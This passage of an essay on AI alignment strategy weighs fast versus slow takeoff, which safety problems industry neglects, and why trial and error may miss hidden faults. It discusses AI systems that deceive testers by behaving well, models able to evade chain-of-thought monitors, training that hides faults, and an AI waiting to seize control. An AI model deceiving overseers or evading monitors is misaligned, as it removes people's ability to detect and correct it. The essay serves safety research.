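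Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose each problem receives 100 researcher-years in total in a fast takeoff, while in a slow takeoff model-assisted judging receives 10,000 and the hidden fault receives 200. If returns are logarithmic and the problems are equally tractable, a researcher-year spent on judging has 99% less leverage in the slow takeoff than in the fast one, while a researcher-year spent on the hidden fault has only 50% less.

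If a fast takeoff again has a 10% chance, the slow scenario contributes 4.5 times as much as the fast one to the expected benefit of work on the hidden fault. Cotton-Barratt and Ord favor concentrating on a fast takeoff because a slow one would bring in many more researchers, but that reason doesn't hold for a problem those researchers ignore. Counting both scenarios, a researcher-year spent on the hidden fault does about five times as much good as one spent on judging.

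This assumes that the researcher can tell which problems industry will ignore. In the example, they would need to be right about one time in five for the slow scenario to contribute as much as the fast one. They also need to ask why a problem is neglected. If companies avoid it because nobody knows how to make progress, an early researcher may fail too.

Shlegeris said in the talk that this kind of foresight might have made his previous year's research twice as good. He also thought he might have done about as well by deciding that it would be nice to know what happens inside neural networks, and then doing good science. A twofold improvement is worth having, but it is much smaller than the fifty-fold difference in leverage between the two projects in the slow scenario above. He planned to keep choosing projects this way, though he called it a controversial bet that might be a mistake.

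He became more confident about the underlying distinction, writing in a later review of the 2022 post that he had been right to make the point and that it still explained many disagreements about AI safety. Another reviewer thought safety researchers often did much worse work because they gave the distinction too little thought.

The approach also assumes a company will use the obvious techniques competently. In his talk, Shlegeris imagined a company close to deploying an extremely powerful AI and asked how research done beforehand could improve its alignment plan. He assumed the company would handle alignment as sensibly as it could, but said he did not feel good about this assumption. If the company is careless, persuading it to use existing methods may achieve more than a clever addition to its plan.

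### Research that needs calendar time

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that people should try to solve the whole technical problem now even if they are certain that takeoff will be slow. Nobody knows how long safety research will take and, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord granted, extra people can't speed up every part of it. Even a very long takeoff is too short if the research takes a year longer.

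Suppose a line of research needs nine years because each experiment depends on the result of the one before, and that takeoff starts in four years and lasts another five. Researchers who start today finish just as takeoff ends, while those who wait for takeoff to begin finish four years too late. If takeoff instead lasts only a month, even the researchers who start today finish almost five years too late.

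So Byrnes has a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't support aiming preparations at a fast takeoff. Long sequential research needs the years before takeoff and the years during it. Even if researchers start early, they can finish in time for a fast takeoff only if the takeoff begins late or the research turns out to be short. An early start helps most when takeoff is slow, but not so slow that newcomers could start from scratch and still finish.

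Byrnes also pointed out that some results lose value the later they come. Researchers who knew that one approach to AGI was much safer than another could try to speed up the safer one, but only if they knew well before developers committed to an approach. His extreme example was a proof that AGI built with current methods can never be safe, so that the only way forward is a worldwide ban on such research. Such a proof would be far more useful today than in five years, and more useful in five years than in ten, however gradual the takeoff.

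He also argued that everyone with a supercomputer, not just a few researchers, has to understand how to avoid a catastrophe and act on it. That kind of persuasion can take decades, as it did when scientists came to accept evolution and plate tectonics. People had to refine the arguments, gather evidence and write better textbooks, and some doubters never changed their minds and had to be replaced by a younger generation.

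But persuasion doesn't always take that long. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a growing consensus in favour of slowing AI progress, which one researcher's resignation from a leading laboratory helped bring about. Years of earlier argument may have made such a rapid shift possible. Agreeing that progress is too fast is also much easier than learning how to make a particular system safe, so Byrnes's point about understanding still partly holds.

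*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues instead that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so it makes sense to give up some time now for more time later. This is plausible for experiments that need powerful models, but less so for a mathematical proof or a change in the direction of the whole field. A researcher who takes both arguments seriously would start early on work that has a long lead time and doesn't need advanced systems, and postpone experiments that better models will make easier.

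### Whether industry's work will help

Ryan Greenblatt thought industry's work would help only if goal-directed systems appear early. A company that sells a translation program may learn a lot about wrong answers but very little about an AI that makes its own plans and resists interference. If such systems arrive only with AGI, people could have a decade of commercial experience with AI and still be unprepared. Early researchers would then have to do much more than fill a few gaps.

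Greenblatt's condition now partly holds, since companies sell agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that carry out programming work over many steps. Engineers therefore encounter some of the problems of goal-directed behaviour in commercial products. But an agent whose goal is to finish a program may have quite different faults from one whose goals extend beyond the task, and fixing the first agent's faults doesn't guarantee anything about the second's.

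Donald Hobson doubted that commercial fixes would carry over to AGI at all. He imagined engineers training a self-driving car in a simulator, where the car keeps finding ways to score well without driving well. Each time, they change the scoring and try again. After a thousand such patches, including a slight preference for looking at street signs, the car behaves reasonably most of the time. The patches are useless for any other kind of AI, and patching until it works is a poor method for a system whose first failure could be catastrophic. If most commercial AI were developed this way, alignment research could gain almost nothing from industry even in a slow takeoff.

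This objection applies more strongly to separate narrow systems than to the general-purpose models that companies now build. A method for training a language model to follow instructions applies to programming, medical questions and correspondence, and the next model will probably need a similar method. Companies can still add narrow patches, though. John Wentworth also worried that training may teach systems to conceal their faults.

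David Krueger, an academic AI researcher, objected that by most reasonable definitions, people with no particular concern about existential risk were already doing most alignment research in 2022. A narrower definition could count only work motivated by existential risk, but then it would be circular to claim that people worried about that risk do most of the work. A definition could also count only methods likely to work on a superintelligence, but nobody knows which methods those are. Krueger thought the safety community had often been too quick to dismiss approaches that looked like hacks.

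Other participants asked him for examples of good alignment research by people without this motivation. One suggested that Shlegeris's argument depended on whether such people were already doing the kind of research that a slow takeoff would multiply. The same participant hoped that AI would eventually develop obvious problems that no hack could fix, so that companies would have to look for deeper solutions, but wouldn't want to rely on this happening.

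If Krueger is right, what others will neglect matters to researchers in a fast takeoff as well as a slow one, because they are a minority in a larger field in both. The two scenarios then differ less than Shlegeris suggested, and in either one it is a mistake to pick a project without looking at what everybody else is doing.

### What companies have taken up since 2022

The growth of published safety research fits much of Shlegeris's prediction for a slow takeoff. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 48 AI safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. Their share of accepted papers rose from 1.0% to 6.1%, and it was 8.3% at the two conferences held so far in 2026. The technical staff of organisations that specialise in AI safety grew much more slowly, from an estimated 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025.

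In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible link to a known safety organisation, funder or major AI laboratory. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with readable full texts had one. Newcomers arrived in large numbers, as Shlegeris expected, but most seem to work outside the specialist groups and leading companies. These counts are rough because they rely on a language model's reading of titles and abstracts and on affiliations that authors state prominently.

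The distribution of papers across topics is more useful for judging what the newcomers neglect. The reasons in the last column are an interpretation of companies' incentives.

| Topic | Accepted safety papers, 2019–2026 | Why a company might want the work |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the inside of models (interpretability) | 657 | To find the causes of errors, although the commercial value is uncertain |
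| Training models to behave as intended | 457 | To make products follow instructions |
| Resistance to attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and safeguards | 783 | To prevent misuse and security breaches |
| Supervising systems whose work people can't easily check | 164 | To judge difficult answers and train better models |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | To avoid a serious incident, with little everyday benefit |
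| Control, meaning ways to use an AI safely even if it is misaligned | 9 | To deploy agents that the company doesn't fully trust |
| Model organisms, which are models deliberately given a fault for study | 5 | To test whether safety methods work |

Work with an obvious use in products or security is far more common than work on scheming or control. However, counting only conference papers exaggerates the difference, because specialist groups publish much of their research as reports, preprints and blog posts. A neglected subject can also acquire a commercial use. For example, once companies let agents act with little supervision, they have a reason to use control methods, which limit the damage an untrustworthy agent can do.

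Interpretability is the hardest case for predicting neglect. It is now the largest topic, but people still disagree about whether safety researchers made it grow or whether companies would have pursued it anyway to understand their products. A researcher who avoided it in 2022 because they expected industry to take care of it might have been right that many others would enter the field, but might also have missed the chance to influence them while it was small.

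Some problems attracted companies' attention only after people had been harmed. In the year to January 2026, Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Some users, including teenagers, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Families sued, and the US Senate held hearings. Shlegeris's mechanism seems to have worked here, since a visible fault in a product led to research on it. But the pressure came from courts and politicians as well as customers, and it came too late for the people who had died.

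The distinction between commercial and catastrophic problems also doesn't fully explain which problems companies neglect. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) found that corporate research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release, and neglects what happens to users, surrounding systems and society once a model is in use. The underexplored subjects include how persuasive models are, even though AI companies consider this among the highest risks. Somebody looking for neglected work in 2022 might have missed these subjects by going straight to the most exotic forms of misalignment.

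Staffing figures give a rough idea of how far companies have moved. For a March 2026 column, which Mint published as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson asked the research firm Glass.ai to count safety staff using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. The firm found 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Its broad definition of safety work included security and protecting users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic said the count of 119 for its own staff left out many people who work on safety within other teams.

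Christiano once predicted that alignment would receive 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risk appeared, while someone who disagreed with him expected 1–5%. The Glass.ai figure falls within the lower range, but it measures the share of staff rather than investment, and much of a company's spending goes on computing power. There is no good earlier figure to compare it with. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people when the company had around 400, but that count leaves out people doing safety work on other teams. It blamed the small number on a shortage of suitable researchers rather than unwillingness to hire. If that shortage persists, greater concern about AI won't immediately produce the large number of researchers that the argument for a slow takeoff relies on.

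The share of the leading companies' publications that concerns safety hasn't risen uniformly either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic may only mean that it began to publicise more of its product research, and a blog post can represent anything from a few days' work to a year's. Still, people who left a safety problem to industry in 2022 couldn't count on every company giving safety a growing share of its attention.

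These researchers' beliefs matter as well as their number. Mowshowitz writes that many people at Anthropic think all the problems are "prosaic" and that the company will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. This is a critic's impression from conversations, not a survey. But staff who hold this view would have little reason to work on the risk that a model behaves perfectly until it can seize control, so that problem would remain a good choice for outsiders.

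Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's culture is worse. In October 2026 he reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Robinson's main worries were about fairly ordinary risks, not human extinction. If Robinson is right, Shlegeris was too optimistic to assume that a company would handle the obvious problems sensibly, and early researchers can't safely leave all of those problems to industry.

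## The case that a slow takeoff does not rescue trial and error

Even a careful company can fix only the faults it notices. The alignment researcher John Wentworth built an argument on this limit in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, and revise it until it works. Wentworth reasoned that if this method is good enough for alignment, people will probably survive anyway. He thought people should concentrate on the futures where the method fails, because those are most of the futures in which AI kills everybody.

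Cotton-Barratt and Ord also wanted to direct effort away from futures that will probably go well without it. But they sorted futures by takeoff speed, while Wentworth sorts them by whether people can see what is wrong with their AI systems. For him, a fast takeoff is only one of several things that can stop trial and error from working. He describes it as a sudden jump in ability, where the first system to make the jump has to be right the first time. Deception is another, since people see nothing to correct in an AI that behaves well to fool them. He considers these two the most obviously dangerous causes but not the most robust, and spends most of his essay on more ordinary failures that can happen at any speed.

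His first step is open to doubt, because trial and error can be capable of solving a problem and still run out of time. If a safe design takes twelve rounds of fixes and the takeoff leaves time for only ten, extra effort could have a lot of leverage even though every fault is visible. Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that his research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but that easier futures can still contribute a lot to the chance of survival. People may also fail to fix a fault they can see. Steven Byrnes pointed out that an AI copying itself across the internet and causing blackouts would be an obvious problem, but that a pandemic is also obvious and people haven't solved it, and Wentworth accepted the point.

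### Faults that more testing can miss

Suppose a software executive pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages reach his dashboard. The developers soon let the program fail silently. Customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time, because the company no longer hears about new faults.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, has the same flaw. People rate what a model does, and training makes the behaviour they like more common. This fixes some faults, but raters repeatedly miss certain kinds of mistake, and training rewards those. This can happen even if the model isn't clever and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Wentworth called RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it was the only alignment method he knew that made problems harder to see. He thought a company building AGI might well notice warning signs,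 train them away without finding the cause, and end up with a model whose faults nobody notices.

Organisations routinely hide problems from themselves, and Wentworth argued that humanity has survived this because twentieth-century human abilities made it hard to wipe out the species. On this argument, a much more capable AI would remove that protection.

The damage from this kind of training depends on what else people look at. If the executive also called customers and never tied anyone's pay to their answers, he would find out about the silent failures. Similarly, AI developers can keep some of their checks out of training. If they don't, extra years of training might leave them less well informed than when they started.

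A fault can also stay hidden because nobody thinks to ask about it. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works perfectly, and he shares the plans with the world without asking whether somebody could easily turn the design into a bomb. The AI would have told him if he had asked, but testing how well the generator produces power would not have prompted him to ask.

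People could ask an AI what questions to ask, but they may be unable to judge its advice. Wentworth's example is a medieval lord at war with someone who can make gunpowder. The lord sees his enemy run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone, which looks no more dangerous than a ritual. One AI warns him that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ritual lets the enemy spy on his defences from afar. He knows too little to tell which is right, even if the AIs debate in front of him. He could mix the powder himself, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from an AI he has no reason to trust. Hiring human experts raises a similar difficulty, because people who know little about a field struggle to tell its good practitioners from the bad ones.

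Some feedback arrives too late to be useful, even in a slow takeoff. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test wouldn't have revealed its harm. By Wentworth's account, it took decades of widespread use to show that lead was making people more stupid and aggressive. He suggests that AI could do something similar, but much worse. If the harm takes twenty years to appear, a five-year takeoff gives little more opportunity to learn from it than a five-week one.

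Finally, people may want something they can't measure. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't show whether someone has helped Bob work out how he ought to vote. Similarly, reported crime can fall because a police force prevents crime or because it discourages complaints. Christiano expected people to notice such problems and improve their measures for a while. But as AI systems got better at pursuing whatever people measured, fixing the measures would become too complicated, and there might never be a moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong.

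### Whether more time finds the last fault

Wentworth made the stronger claim that the extra chances to try again in a slow takeoff don't make alignment much easier, because the hard part consists of faults that aren't obvious. His example was a portable air conditioner with excellent customer ratings. It blew hot air out of the window through a single hose, which caused warm outside air to leak into the home, so the machine cooled the space in front of it while heating the rest of the house. None of the reviews he saw mentioned this. He thought customers who had missed the flaw would still miss it a few years later, and that people would miss faults in AI in the same way.

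Wentworth later tested a single-hose air conditioner in his apartment, using cardboard to add a second hose. He had predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50%, but it rose by only 10% to 19%. He then looked at a run with the air conditioner off and found that the room had still stayed much cooler than the air outside, so a large part of the difference had other causes. Relative to that run, the air conditioner with its fan on high cooled the room by 1.4°C with one hose and 2.8°C with two. He warned readers to be suspicious of this comparison because he had not planned it in advance.

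His first measurement had missed what he cared about, and he expects the same to happen with AI. But a better comparison helped him see why, and it also helped that he knew which flaw he was looking for.

Wentworth illustrated his claim with numbers in a discussion of the original example. Suppose a group can find 80% of a system's faults but would never think to look for the other 20%. They find half of the 80% in the first week, half of the remainder over the next two weeks, half of what is then left over the next four, and so on. They have found 60% of all the faults after three weeks and about 79% after two and a half years, but they never get past 80%. If one of the faults they can't find is fatal, the extra years won't save them. Wentworth therefore thought that anyone who expects a slow takeoff to make alignment much easier must show that no such fault exists.

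Tom Davidson replied that this requires too much, because extra time is worth having as long as it has some chance of revealing the last fatal fault. Wentworth answered that it would take a miracle for there to be no undiscoverable fatal faults.

Another reader doubted that faults divide so neatly into those people find quickly and those they never find, because people can notice a problem and narrow down its source without understanding it. The Romans, for example, linked malaria to "bad air" without knowing how it spreads. Wentworth drew a comparison with a coin that lands heads fifty times in a row, which is much more likely to have two heads than a 1% chance of landing tails. He thought that if somebody has missed a fault for six months, they will probably go on missing it.

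An invented example shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose a system has five hidden faults, any of which would be fatal. A correction cycle is one round of noticing a fault, diagnosing it, fixing it and checking the fix. If each cycle has a 20% chance of removing each fault that remains, independently of the others, then after n cycles

chance that all five are gone = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)⁵

The table also gives the results for a less effective search and a more effective one.

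| Chance of removing each fault per cycle | After 1 cycle | After 5 cycles | After 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.001% | 0.06% | 11% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 14% | 94% |
| 50% | 3% | 85% | over 99.9% |

If people have a 20% chance of removing each of five faults in each cycle, they remove more than three on average in five cycles, but have only about a one-in-seven chance of removing all five. With fifteen more cycles, they are very likely to remove them all. On these assumptions, a slow takeoff is very valuable.

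If there is also a sixth fatal fault that testing can never reveal, the chance of removing all six is zero, whether there is time for one cycle, five or twenty.

Nobody knows whether the sixth fault exists. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the chance of success is 1.4% after five cycles and 9.4% after twenty. The extra fifteen cycles add 8 percentage points, compared with 81 if the sixth fault certainly didn't exist. Davidson is right that extra time can help even if it isn't guaranteed to reveal every fault. But if Wentworth is right that the absence of such a fault would be a miracle, the benefit is much smaller than 8 points.

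The example also assumes that people search equally well in every cycle. Suppose instead that they train away the symptoms they see, which makes the remaining faults harder to spot. If the chance of removing each of the original five faults is 20% in the first cycle and halves in each later one, the chance of removing them all is about 0.5% after five cycles and still about 0.5% after twenty, so a slow takeoff would help little if people used the time this way.

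### The first critical try

People could also find most faults in weaker systems and still fail the first time they operate an AI intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky called this the "first critical try" and argued that they must get alignment right on it. If they failed, nobody would be left to improve the next design.

This claim is compatible with learning useful things about alignment before the critical try, though people often confuse it with the claim that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. The first crewed landing on the Moon, for example, had to work, but engineers had already tested the engines and flown the lander in space.

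Yudkowsky granted that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and thought they could work out how to align AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but complained that Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that nobody can learn from experiments beforehand. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by reproducing alignment failures on a small scale and by improving their methods for understanding models. He thinks the need to succeed the first time makes the institutional problem much harder, because a company can build AGI without solving alignment, but has a much smaller effect on the scientific problem.

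The remaining disagreement is about how well lessons from weak systems apply to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects some faults to appear only when a system is already dangerous. For instance, an AI might not try to replace its programmers until it sees a real chance of success. He also argues that if deceptive good behaviour appears about as early as the typical fault, roughly half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after it, when people can no longer take good behaviour at face value. Researchers could try to produce the later faults early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict which faults matter, produce them, and find solutions that still work on a far more capable system.

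Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance as well. If they fail to solve it, people die regardless of the other faults. If they succeed, they can see the other faults and study those. He also doubted that AI would have to leap from safe to dangerous levels of intelligence, since developers can keep training it as its abilities gradually increase.

Takeoff speed affects how much this gradual training helps. Suppose researchers need six months to understand a system well enough to trust their results. If ability on some scale doubles every year, the newest system by then is about 1.4 times as able as the one they studied. If ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as able, even though progress is continuous. A slow takeoff doesn't remove the first critical try, because a fatal failure is final however long people have prepared. But it may let people prepare on systems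 much more like the one that has to work.

### A careful attempt at trial and error

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, explores how trial and error might go under favourable conditions in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He starts with an AI that is roughly corrigible, meaning it usually accepts correction and shutdown, and asks whether people could gradually make it fully corrigible.

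His imagined system, Yunna, has about human-level ability and can run as thousands of cooperating copies. It answers to one wise and cautious man, and it thinks in words that people can read. Specialists examine its inner workings, security experts look for weaknesses in its containment, and staff set traps to catch it misbehaving. Training rewards it for accepting shutdown and for reporting any copy that suggests a scheme.

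Harms sorted Wentworth's reasons for failure into three groups and guessed how likely each was to cause disaster. He gave sudden jumps in ability a 25% chance, deception and hidden faults 50%, and confusion about what to aim for or how to measure it 70%. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms thinks trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless, and he expects the attempt to fail. He disagrees with Wentworth about whether anyone can already know that it would fail.

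Harms's guesses support Wentworth's view that a fast takeoff is only part of the problem. Under those guesses, eliminating the risk of sudden jumps would raise the chance of success from 11% to only 15%, while halving the risk from confusion would raise it to 24%. But a slow takeoff would also give philosophers and researchers longer to work out what corrigibility means, which Harms considers the hardest part.

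In a comment on Harms's essay, Wentworth objected that training can reward a model for appearing to search its own mind for schemes but can't directly reward it for doing so, and that pretending might be easier than searching. Harms answered with the example of a student who gets cookies for correct algebra answers. A few correct answers don't prove that the student understands algebra, but a teacher can also look for cheating devices, leave the room, set harder questions and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding.

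Wentworth rejected this whole approach. He thinks people who use something easy to observe as evidence about something hard to observe usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and would do better to ignore the evidence. This is too strong as a general rule, since his own air-conditioner measurements became informative once he had a comparison. But testing motives is harder than testing algebra, because a model that recognises a test can change its behaviour.

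### Evidence from GPT-6 Astra

Harms assumed people could read Yunna's thoughts. Many recent models do write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026).

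In September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Its model card reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also includes some reassuring results. It reports that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, but that most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. OpenAI had not seen Astra hide reasoning inside ordinary, apparently unrelated text, and found it less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

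Wentworth's argument makes these results hard to interpret. If a model breaks fewer rules in tests while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor, it may be better behaved, or it may have faults that testers no longer see. Astra's ability to evade monitors when instructed doesn't show that it evades them otherwise, but it means people would have more trouble noticing if it did.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes several experts who worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. OpenAI had used "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers of a network repeatedly. The experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide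 standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

If the experts are right, a slow takeoff could give researchers more models to study but less insight into each one. In the five-fault example, four times as many attempts wouldn't make up for the reduced insight, because twenty cycles with a 5% chance of removing each fault do slightly worse than five cycles with a 20% chance.

Testing can still catch faults in a model's behavior, even if its reasoning is hard to read. If a company finds in internal tests that a new model often exceeds the limits its developers set, and cancels the release, trial and error will have exposed a serious fault before the public got the model.

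But the testers in this example knew to look for that fault, and they couldn't tell from finding it how many less visible ones they had missed. Trial and error would have worked as people hope if the company then found out why the model exceeded its limits and removed the cause. If it instead trained the model only until the tests stopped detecting the behaviour, it might repeat the software executive's mistake.

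### Research that makes faults visible

Methods that reveal hidden faults are useful at every takeoff speed, but their leverage varies. In the five-fault example, a method that raises the chance of removing each fault from 20% to 50% per cycle raises the chance of success from 0.03% to 3% if there is time for one cycle. With five cycles, the chance of success rises from 14% to 85%. With twenty, people would probably succeed without the method, so it adds only about 6 percentage points.

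A fast takeoff therefore requires a much better method. With only one cycle, people need an 87% chance of removing each fault to have an even chance of removing all five. They also need the method before takeoff starts, because they won't have a later cycle in which to use it.

The pattern is different for faults that ordinary testing can never reveal. Suppose a new way of looking inside models raises the chance of having no such faults left from 10% to 20%, and each of the other five obstacles has a 20% chance of being removed per cycle. The new method then adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of success after twenty cycles, but only 1.4 points after five and almost nothing after one, because people still need time to deal with the other obstacles. Wentworth is right that more testing can't replace a way of seeing hidden faults, but somebody who has such a method has good reason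 to care about takeoff speed.

Wentworth favours mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside a system. He agrees that more time would help researchers develop them, but he doesn't think this work particularly needs experiments on weak AI. Christiano expects researchers to learn more from experiments. He also considers Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, though he agrees that it is a hard problem and that many people are too optimistic about it.

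Researchers can check any such method by planting faults in models and seeing whether a separate team finds them. If the team finds two out of ten, that gives a rough estimate of its chance of finding similar faults. The estimate could be far too high for faults that nobody has thought of, so the test is better for exposing a weak method than for proving that a model is safe.

Developers also have to decide whether to train against a detection method that works or keep it out of training. Training a model against every warning sign may remove some faults, but it also rewards the model for avoiding detection. Keeping some methods out of training preserves an independent check, although each repair developers make after seeing the results still selects slightly for models that evade it. That effect could add up over twenty correction cycles, so developers in a slow takeoff need a supply of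 new checks as well as the patience to keep using the old ones.

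## The case for preparing to use AI labour during the takeoff

AI could eventually do much of the work of finding faults and devising new checks. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra said there may be a period when AI can do a great deal of research but people can still control it. Her plan is to redirect as much AI labour as possible during that period from building more capable AI to protecting people from it. If this plan works, most safety research will happen during the takeoff, and people can do a lot of good beforehand by preparing to use AI labour.

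### Cotra's plan

The period begins when AI has automated all or almost all of the research at a leading AI company. Progress that people expected to take ten to thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. The systems doing this research may not be very dangerous themselves, but they would soon produce systems that are.

Cotra expects that, by default, about twelve months will pass between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that could easily take over the world. Her plan needs at least six months to a year. If AI becomes superintelligent within days or weeks of crossing some threshold, people probably won't notice the opportunity in time. Her estimate is close to the line between a fast takeoff and a slow one, so a moderate error could decide whether the plan is possible.

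She would much rather the transition took ten or twenty years. She would also rather AI capabilities rose slowly than stopped for ten years and then jumped. By default, almost all AI labour would go into making AI more capable, while in a complete pause none would. Redirecting part of that labour is a partial pause, and it gives people something useful to do with the time they gain.

Cotra admits that it sounds crazy to expect the source of a problem to solve it, but thinks people have often used technology this way. Cars helped criminals escape but also helped the police chase them, and people now use computers to detect the hacking that computers made possible. However, societies had decades to adapt to cars and may have only a year to adapt to AI.

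The first job for AI labour would be to align the next generation of AI, which would then help align the generation after that. AI could also find and patch weaknesses in power grids and weapons systems before attackers exploit them. In biodefence, it could help people detect new pathogens, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment. Cotra would also like AI to help people reason and negotiate better, for example by finding a policy that most of a divided public would accept, or an agreement that both the United States and China would sign.

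OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this idea in their published safety plans, but Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, noted that none had committed to redirecting a particular share of its AI labour.

### How the plan could fail

If the plan fails, Cotra thinks the most likely reason is that companies never redirect much labour, because doing so risks losing their lead. She imagined a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people, of whom perhaps 100 work on safety. That is slightly fewer than the 119 human safety workers Glass.ai counted at Anthropic.

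An agreement between companies to devote half their computing power to safety might break competition law. A government could require this instead, but its inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to decide what counts as safety research. A company might also spend most of the period debating whether to act. Cotra would like companies to avoid a sudden reorganisation by steadily increasing the share of their AI labour devoted to safety as the systems improve.

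AI abilities could also develop in an unhelpful order. Developers can most easily train AI on tasks with quick and reliable feedback, such as writing a program that runs. Cotra observed that AI already helped her friends in machine learning much more than it helped her with strategy and grant decisions. A lot of safety research resembles machine learning, so it should benefit early, but policy design and moral philosophy may not.

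In the worst case, AI might be very good at AI research and useless for everything else until it discovers a method that quickly produces a general superintelligence. People would then know for months that a takeoff was under way but be unable to use AI to prepare for it. Cotra's partial remedy is to have these AIs work on the skills that their successors would otherwise lack.

AI might also learn to design a dangerous virus before it can design a defence, or it might design a defence that nobody can manufacture in time. It is harder to train an AI to run a year-long project with thousands of workers than to write a proposal, because people can judge a proposal in an afternoon but need a year to find out whether the AI can run the project.

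Charities and universities may also be unable to buy the AI labour they need. A company with a large lead could keep its best systems to itself, or charge as much as it would gain by using the same chips to improve its AI. Cotra expected the leading companies to be about a month apart when the period begins, which would force them to keep selling to customers. The gap could widen later if each improvement speeds up the next. A foundation can protect itself against rising prices by investing in chip companies, or by owning chips and renting them out until it needs them, but it would still need permission to run the newest models.

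Even a foundation with enough money and access might act too slowly. At Open Philanthropy, where Cotra then worked, more than 80% of grant money went to people's salaries, and a proposal sometimes had to pass through four layers of staff. She suggested that most of the money might eventually go to AI labour instead. A foundation that wants to spend a billion dollars on AI labour within weeks has to decide beforehand who can approve the spending and on what evidence.

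### What can wait for better AI

Spending years on a problem that AI will soon solve within hours would be wasteful. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought consider which problems people can safely postpone. They argue that some cannot wait, either because they will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to solve them or because their solutions work only if people begin them before the takeoff.

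Alignment can't wait for an aligned superintelligence, and new weapons might appear before one exists. Agreements to share power after AGI could also come too late if countries wait to make them. A country that doesn't know whether it will win the race has a reason to promise the losers a share, but much less reason once it is clearly ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people must start reforming slow institutions beforehand.

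Cotra's plan lets people postpone more preparation, because they would get help from AI that is useful and controllable but not yet superintelligent. How much they can postpone depends on takeoff speed. Suppose a stockpile of protective equipment takes three years to build without AI and eighteen months with it, because factories and deliveries still take time. If the threat appears two years after AI becomes useful, people can wait for AI before starting. If it appears after six months, AI can help with only the last third of the work, so people would need to start two years before AI becomes useful to finish the first two-thirds without it.

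Decisions by people and institutions are especially hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a century of technological progress in ten years to progress at the normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people use that time well, but voters and officials would still need to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

The preparations Cotra would start now mostly have long lead times:

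- Build the physical infrastructure for biodefence, including stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines.
- Make the idea of a treaty to slow AI familiar to the public and to politicians, which she thinks takes years.
- Remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI, so that regulators can keep up with the companies they regulate.
- Have safety organisations test regularly whether AI can do parts of their work, so that they notice when it becomes useful.

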